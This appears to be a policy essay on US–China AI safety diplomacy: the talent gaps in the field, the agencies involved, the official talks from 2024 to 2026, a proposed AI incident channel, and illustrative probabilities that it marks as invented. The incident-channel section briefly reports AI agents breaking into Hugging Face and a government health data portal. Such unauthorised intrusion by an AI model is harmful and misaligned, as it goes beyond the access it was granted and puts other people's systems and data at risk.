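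A head-count can't show whether the field is limited more by language or by access and trust. Of the twelve specialists counted earlier, three had a stated Chinese skill or degree and three had regular Chinese counterparts. The answer also depends on the task, since an additional analyst who couldn't contribute to a dialogue could still read draft standards.

### The case for language

The best argument that language is the scarcer resource is that useful public documents go unread, as those on CnAISDA did for four months. Small differences in wording also matter in negotiations. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied US–China talks as a GovAI fellow, points out in ChinaTalk that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". Such words can refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. An agreement achieves little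 if the two countries understand its terms differently, and an interpreter who translates every word correctly may not stop the meeting to explain the difference. Experts in unofficial talks still spend time clarifying terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

Fluency may also earn trust, since a Chinese official has some reason to take more seriously a visitor who has read the official's speeches in Chinese. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps. 80,000 Hours thinks that people in China-based jobs will struggle to make progress without strong Chinese and familiarity with the culture, but it calls Mandarin merely "helpful" for China analysts at American and British think tanks.

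### The case for access and trust

Software can already do much of the translation, but it can't secure meetings. Many of the Chinese scientists most sought after by foreigners read papers and sign statements in English. Geoffrey Hinton met a Politburo member because of his reputation. Better Mandarin would not have persuaded the companies that refused to meet the US congressional commission in 2026.

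Meetings can also provide information that isn't in any document. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Americans a reason to want talks and Chinese participants a reason to say less in them.

Access can exist without trust. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line the two countries had set up for crises. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

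Opinions differ about how much trust the two governments need. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the main obstacle to cooperation is political rather than technical, and official talks probably need a minimum of mutual trust to make progress. The commentary recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before they meet. The center is Chinese, and China most wants to discuss American restrictions, so this advice may reflect China's interests. But a China-US Focus article also says official talks tend to stall over restrictions and sanctions.

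But Edelman observed that the center's own dialogue with Brookings has lasted seven years without such trust. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue from precedents such as a military agreement on safety at sea that US–China dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them, and they don't include trust among these conditions.

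On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new restrictions didn't prevent a statement of principle, at least on the American account, but they could still make Chinese engineers reluctant to explain how they test a model.

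Governments could also choose talks that need less trust. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that each side share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, without making its own precautions depend on the other's. If neither side gives anything up in exchange, neither has to check that the other has kept its promise. But such talks can't produce the mutual slowdown that many people in the AI risk field want.

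### What if officials can't act?

Comparing only language and access leaves out other inputs, such as technical knowledge, standing with one's own government, and officials with the power to act. In the example, if every dialogue also needed an official who could use the results, and none existed, the group could sustain no useful dialogues, however many analysts and counterparts it had.

Asia Society thinks both governments are close to this position. It argues that a lasting agreement on advanced AI needs five functions, and that no agency in either country performs all five. The table lists, by function, the main agencies that Asia Society discusses.

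| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| National-security review | National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies | CAC, the security ministries and the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | NDRC and the industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury, through the trade talks | Foreign ministry |
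| Approval at the top | The president | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee |

In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily and it can't stop them from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The NSA has more power and a lot of technical skill, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for a first meeting with China. The Treasury secretary is close to the president, but the department has little experience with AI and a small staff.

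A June 2026 executive order began to connect these agencies. It created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and encouraged companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Asia Society considers the process incomplete because it is voluntary and focuses on cyberattacks.

China has a similar problem. The foreign ministry can't direct the regulators, and the institutes can test models but can't set national-security priorities. CAISI has no exact Chinese counterpart, since CnAISDA does no testing itself, so even deciding who should meet with whom could be difficult.

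Asia Society therefore expects an endorsement by the two presidents to produce "a channel, not a process" unless the agencies behind it change. It predicts at least a year or two of work on technical exchanges, political oversight and a few narrow measures, starting with risks that both sides already recognize. It claims that disorganization can prevent cooperation even when leaders want it, but not that organization matters more than rivalry or distrust.

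The description of the agencies is convincing, but there is less evidence that their weakness causes talks to fail. Asia Society's main example is the 2024 Geneva meeting, which it thinks led nowhere because generalists ran it. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the Americans did send technical experts, but that China sent political and foreign policy officials. Leaders have also reached agreements without better agencies, including the one in Shenzhen and a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, but agreeing to such a principle doesn't require testing a model.

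Cooperation on more technical matters would be a harder test. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). In September the two sides had discussed AI as part of trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names the leading participants as Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Vice Premier He Lifeng, whose main responsibilities are finance and trade. They can authorize an exchange about testing but will need other people to carry it out.

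People outside government may also find that their own officials don't listen to them. Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials with experience of official talks and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They rated twelve topics for an official dialogue from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

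Thirteen people found through Kimmel's own contacts and referrals can't represent either profession. The former officials may also be too gloomy, since their experience comes from other subjects. Still, they resemble the people an AI risk organization would have to convince. Kimmel concludes that the AI safety community needs a better message for policymakers who have been through years of difficult talks with China.

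### Which input binds for each task

| Task | Binding input | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring released models | Technical testing | Fairly strong |
| Monitoring policy | Chinese readers with time to publish in English | Moderate |
| Interpretation | Knowledge of the speaker, or someone to ask | Weak |
| Unofficial dialogue | Counterparts who can pass a message on | Moderate |
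| Advice to negotiators | Technical experts whom officials trust | Moderate for the shortage, weak for its effects |

The evidence on monitoring is strongest for released models, because American and British institutes have measured their abilities without needing Chinese documents. Language matters more for monitoring policy, but the neglected documents on CnAISDA are only one example of this, and newsletters now cover much of what Chinese regulators publish.

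Understanding what Chinese researchers mean often takes more than a translation. Some have argued that they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily hear this as a demand for American technology. The researchers might want the technology, or they might be describing how testing works. Someone who knew them would be more likely to tell which, but there is no good evidence on how often such people judge correctly.

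In **unofficial dialogue**, an interpreter can make up for a participant's lack of Chinese, but not for a counterpart's lack of influence. The evidence for this is mostly participants' testimony and the presence of the same few Chinese experts at so many meetings. Technical knowledge may matter as much as contacts. A commenter on Lao Mein (2023), *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, who had done business in China, thought senior Chinese leaders responded much better to engineering arguments than to emotional ones. Another commenter complained that the post contained almost no evidence, and the comment about leaders contains almost none either.

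**Advice to negotiators** requires different expertise depending on the subject. Kimmel's respondents gave some of their best combined scores to talks on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and Asia Society also thinks these might be among the easiest subjects to start with. On nuclear risks, much of the American expertise is in the Energy Department, whose nuclear agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. A China specialist at a non-profit could help negotiators understand the other side's documents, but couldn't replace those testers.

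### Whether one input can replace another

The formula assumes that no number of analysts can make up for a missing counterpart. That is roughly true for a meeting next month, but over several years analysts can gain counterparts of their own. If one in five analysts who spent a year in Beijing gained a trusted counterpart there, sending five would produce one counterpart on average, and the seventh analyst might be worth hiring after all. The one-in-five rate is invented, and nobody seems to know the real one.

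Experience suggests that people and institutions acquire language, access and trust together. According to Brookings, both teams in its dialogue with Tsinghua worked discreetly for years, partly to help their governments become confident enough to discuss AI and security directly. Their members learned the subject and each other's vocabulary while they built the relationship.

Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer in China, argued in 2023 that the real shortage was of "interfaces", people who could navigate both Western effective altruism and China's technical community. His example was the founder of a Chinese alignment research group who paid for everything himself because he couldn't find his way through Western non-profit funding. Chinese effective altruists weren't funding him either, and Lao Mein guessed that each side was waiting for the other to get in touch. Someone who knew both the founder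 and the possible donors could have helped him, while a translator or a ministry contact might not have.

If language skills are the scarcer resource, an organization can fix the shortage within months by hiring a Chinese graduate or paying a translator. Trusted counterparts take longer to find, so a funder should fund one recurring meeting for five years, with mostly the same staff, rather than five new meetings. Hiring someone who already has good contacts is faster, but it only moves those contacts from one organization to another.

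If technical knowledge is missing, the next hire should perhaps be a model evaluator willing to learn about China, or a China specialist who can spend a year at a government testing institute. Non-profits can't give CAISI power over model releases, but they can have useful advice ready. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments on the AI dialogue, as it did on tariffs, and ask which safety efforts would be less successful without the other country's government. An organization could write its answer in advance.

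An organization that doesn't know whether it is shorter on language skills or on access and trust could list the China projects it abandoned in the past two years and note what each one lacked. If most of them stopped because nobody in Beijing replied, hiring another translator would probably not help.

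## What one more channel to Chinese policymakers is worth

A new channel to China makes a catastrophe less likely only if it reaches someone who shapes Chinese policy. That person has to understand the message, change position because of it, and get a policy adopted. Companies or agencies then have to comply, and the policy has to actually reduce the risk.

### From a conversation to lower risk

If each step depends on the one before, the chance that every step succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. The probabilities below are invented to show how the arithmetic works, because nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

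| Link | Invented probability, if the earlier links hold | Whole chain if this link gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | 80% | 0.41% |
| Understanding | 60% | 0.42% |
| Changed position | 10% | 0.72% |
| Policy | 30% | 0.48% |
| Compliance | 50% | 0.43% |
| Less risk | 50% | 0.43% |

With no gains, the result is:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0036

That is 0.36%, or about one chance in 280. Adding ten percentage points helps most at "changed position", the weakest link, because it doubles that link's probability. Even perfect contact would raise the total only to 0.45%, so a funder who pays for more meetings with the same people is working on a link with little room to improve. But ten points may cost far more at the weakest link than at any other, and someone who thinks Chinese officials are easy to persuade but can't control their companies would rank the links differently.

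A new channel is also worth less when others already exist. Suppose existing channels have a 90% chance of getting the message to the right people. Adding a channel with its own 80% chance would raise that to 98%. The gain would be 8 points instead of 80, so the new channel's value would be a tenth of what it would otherwise be, or 0.036%. It could be lower still if the new channel runs through the same Tsinghua professors as the existing ones, because it will usually fail when they do. A channel to people whom nobody else reaches, such as staff at the CAC, would keep most of its value.

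The chain leaves out some benefits. A channel might correct a Western official's mistake about China, or help two governments talk in a crisis, without changing anyone's position in Beijing.

### What the two governments held and agreed

Official talks are a useful test of the chain because governments have contact that no non-profit can match. Reports differ on which meeting was the first. The Los Angeles Times reports that the United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI at the 2023 summit in Woodside, California. The two governments held their first dialogue specifically about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026.

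The source for that was China's commerce ministry, whose spokesperson had said more precisely that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had noted in July that it would also be the first under the Trump administration. The New York meeting was therefore the first session of a new dialogue, after the first official one in Geneva.

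| Date | Meeting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | No joint statement or project |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a dialogue between the governments |
| 20 September 2026 | He and Bessent in New York | First session of the new dialogue; US proposes an incident channel |
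| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Agreement on the incident channel; next session due in November |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | On the American account, humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The Chinese foreign ministry announced the May agreement in a short statement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time, though Trump and Bessent more or less confirmed the plan in interviews. The talks took about 18 weeks to begin, although Bessent had expected them within four to eight, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

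In September China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described the results in similar terms but added that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Two days after the summit, the foreign ministry said only that it valued the American position and respected the American wording. Anyone who read only the White House version would think Beijing had adopted the term.

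The American and Chinese accounts of November differ more. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump says he and Xi agreed that some limits on AI are good"). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said more specifically that both sides agreed "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays a Chinese account in which Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account doesn't mention military operations,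 so the evidence for the military commitment comes from American statements.

It is also unclear whether He and Bessent held their second session. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* said it would take place before the end of November, but accounts of the Shenzhen summit mention only the presidents' discussion.

### How far the talks got along the chain

Contact in Geneva was good, since the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and the industry ministry all took part alongside the Chinese foreign ministry. But the talks did not change China's position. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

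The newspaper doesn't say which country the four came from, and its account is mostly about disappointed American hopes. The official Chinese summary supports part of that account, since it includes strong objections to American restrictions. Geopolitechs thought the tone was fairly positive, but it was relying on the two governments' public summaries, and such summaries rarely say that a meeting went badly. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". If he is right, they understood the proposal well enough but didn't trust the motive, and a better translation would not have helped.

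The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons got further. AI Safety China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing it, and the dialogue did come first, which is consistent with that claim. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". But it required little change from the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that China had planned to let a machine make those decisions.

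The statement is also narrower than some reports suggest. The Los Angeles Times says the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House text covers only decisions to use the weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president believed it and ordered a launch, neither country would have violated the statement. The published sentence also gives neither side a way to check what the other does. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed controls.

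The talks restarted in 2026 mainly because of a change in Washington. Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest. Then Anthropic released Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Just before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that formal talks had almost no support among American policymakers, but the presidents agreed to them within days.

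One new model thus changed positions in about a month that two years of advocacy had not changed. This suggests that positions respond more to events than to conversation, which affects how much a channel is worth.

The American lead in AI may have helped too. Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in it makes him freer to approve talks. If they are right, a few more strong Chinese models could weaken both sides' interest in talks.

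Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had taken over the Geneva session. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they were not on the agenda in New York, according to 蕭, in *中美經貿磋商紐約展開 美方提議建立AI安全對話機制* ("US–China trade talks open in New York as the US proposes an AI safety mechanism"). The Chinese readout is too short to confirm this. Holding the AI dialogue inside trade talks may make it easier to keep chips out of the dialogue, because China can raise them with the same people later in the talks.

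A drawback of this arrangement is that Bessent, who asks China to be open about AI accidents, also helps decide which chips China may use. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the chip restrictions that Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### The incident channel

On 20 September Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Such a channel can be useful even if China doesn't accept American views about runaway AI and neither country slows down. It only has to work when one country's AI system does something alarming and the other government must decide whether it was an attack.

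Such a day is easy to imagine after the summer of 2026. In July, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack.

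The two governments still have to settle most of the details. Paul Triolo told VOA that each would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

How often the two sides would speak depends heavily on the threshold. Triolo thinks the likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two sides might speak every few weeks under Triolo's version, but perhaps only once in several years under Chan's. Frequent calls would keep the staff in practice but would also give each side more chances to learn about the other's weaknesses.

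Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later. That seems sensible, since two named people who can phone each other are more useful than a hotline that was announced at a summit but never set up.

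There has been little visible progress since September, and no published account shows the channel in use. In September, Bessent said the next step was to define protocols for uncontrollable agents and for cyber and biological threats from non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. By 10 November, he was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

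Even a working line could fail. The Chinese military didn't answer an American call during the 2023 balloon crisis. If someone does answer, they have to believe the caller, and lack of belief was the problem in the war game that American and Chinese experts played with two invented countries. The planned exchange of testing methods could therefore do more for the incident channel than the phone line itself.

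### What unofficial channels can take credit for

The nuclear statement is the best case for unofficial dialogue having contributed to an official agreement. By April 2024 the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi said much the same seven months later. Years of discussion may have made the idea familiar to Chinese officials, and so easier to approve. But the United States already held this position, and no Chinese official seems to have said publicly what led Beijing to agree. Without the dialogue, American diplomats would probably still have proposed the sentence, but it is much less certain that China would have accepted it as soon.

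The incident channel is a weaker case. In May 2026, four months before Bessent made his proposal, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who takes part in the same dialogue, called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. By then governments had been considering the idea for years. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced at Woodside in 2023 that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI.

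Timing is another reason not to overstate what unofficial dialogues achieve. They continued throughout the two years when the governments held no AI talks, but they didn't bring those talks back. They more likely kept people and proposals ready for when the governments wanted them. R. David Edelman, a participant, is also modest about them, telling Brookings that they can never claim more access than official dialogues and that he hopes they contribute better ideas.

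Conveners could collect better evidence of their influence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Before then, a convener could give a third party a dated list of proposals, and later compare it with what the governments announce. If the list was the first place an unusual threshold for reporting incidents appeared, and both governments then adopted that threshold, that would be good evidence of influence. Adopting a phrase like "human control" would not show influence, because almost everyone uses it.

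### Skeptics and supporters

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, considers the AI rivalry worse than the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't have trust and we can't verify." His argument is strong against an agreement to slow down, because a country that secretly kept training its best models could gain a great deal and its rival might not find out in time. The argument is much weaker against exchanging test methods, which involves no promise to verify.

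Other skeptics suspect that talks are a tactic. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind the United States. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations under Obama, which Washington came to think had disadvantaged American companies. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in artificial general intelligence as it claims. He says its leading developers lack computing power, and some admit they may never catch up.

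Chinese skeptics have the same suspicion about the United States. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules applied equally to its own companies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation but says China would not accept risk assessments or reviews that the United States defined alone.

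Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. If he is right, another channel would add little, because the obstacle is rivalry rather than a lack of conversation.

Supporters mostly respond by proposing more modest goals. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins says a formal agreement may be nearly impossible but isn't necessary, because the presidents can create political space just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Sam Bresnick of CSET would start with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. This needs neither trust nor verification. If Chinese engineers learn from an American accident and fix their own agents, they protect themselves,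 and everyone else benefits too.

Other supporters value talks for the insight they give Washington into Chinese AI. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, even mentioned learning how to exploit the technology's vulnerabilities.

The skeptics have the better argument about a mutual slowdown, but the supporters are more convincing about small exchanges. Many people in the AI risk field care most about the slowdown, so successful small exchanges matter to them mainly if they lead to larger agreements. The record since 2024 is too short to show whether they do.

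### Whether an official dialogue makes unofficial ones redundant

An official dialogue makes unofficial ones less useful for carrying messages. Washington no longer needs a retired general to tell Beijing that it is worried about rogue agents, because Bessent can tell He Lifeng. An official dialogue also counts as one of the existing channels, which in the example reduced the value of a new channel to a tenth.

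Unofficial talks become more useful for working out details, because officials are now waiting for the results. Bessent and He will need someone to tell them what counts as an AI incident. Suppose the official dialogue doubled the chance that a changed position becomes policy, from 30% to 60%. A channel that reached new people would then have a 0.72% chance of success, up from 0.36%. One that mostly duplicated existing contacts would have a 0.072% chance, still only a fifth of the original 0.36%.

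The value of a new channel therefore depends mainly on whom it adds. Another annual meeting of well-known scientists and former diplomats would probably add little. A small working group of security engineers from Chinese and American AI companies might add much more, because they could agree on what an incident report should contain, though the group would need strict rules against leaking sensitive knowledge. In early September Xiao noted that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the official dialogue. That may make officials unusually willing to listen to a Chinese expert with a specific proposal.

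Unofficial channels could also keep the two countries in contact if official talks broke off again. They did this between 2024 and 2026, but Xiao says Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet. She wants meetings online or in third countries, where scientists can disagree openly without putting later travel or their institutions at risk. A crisis that stopped the official dialogue could easily keep Chinese scientists at home as well, and the unofficial channels would then fail too.

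### Why most attempts achieve little

80,000 Hours expects the median person who works on coordination between China and the West to have little impact, but still recommends the work to some people. The invented chain shows how both can be reasonable. If each channel has a 0.36% chance of success, about 996 out of 1,000 will fail, so the median channel achieves nothing and the argument for funding channels depends entirely on the four or so that succeed.

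Those four could matter enormously. If a success lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people by one percentage point, each channel would save 288,000 lives on average (0.0036 × 0.01 × 8 billion). A funder should be more suspicious of an estimate like this, because stakes this large make almost any small probability look worth paying for. They also magnify mistakes. If the same channel had a 0.5% chance of causing an equally large setback, compared with its 0.36% chance of success, it would do more harm than good on average, however high the stakes.

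One careless person could cause a setback, which is why 80,000 Hours advises people not to act alone. The same few Chinese experts take part in many of the dialogues. If a newcomer published an adviser's private doubts about government policy, the adviser might withdraw from every dialogue, including some the newcomer had never heard of. A newcomer who spent a year in an existing dialogue before starting a new one would be less likely to make such a mistake, and would learn whether the people they hope to reach already have someone to talk to.
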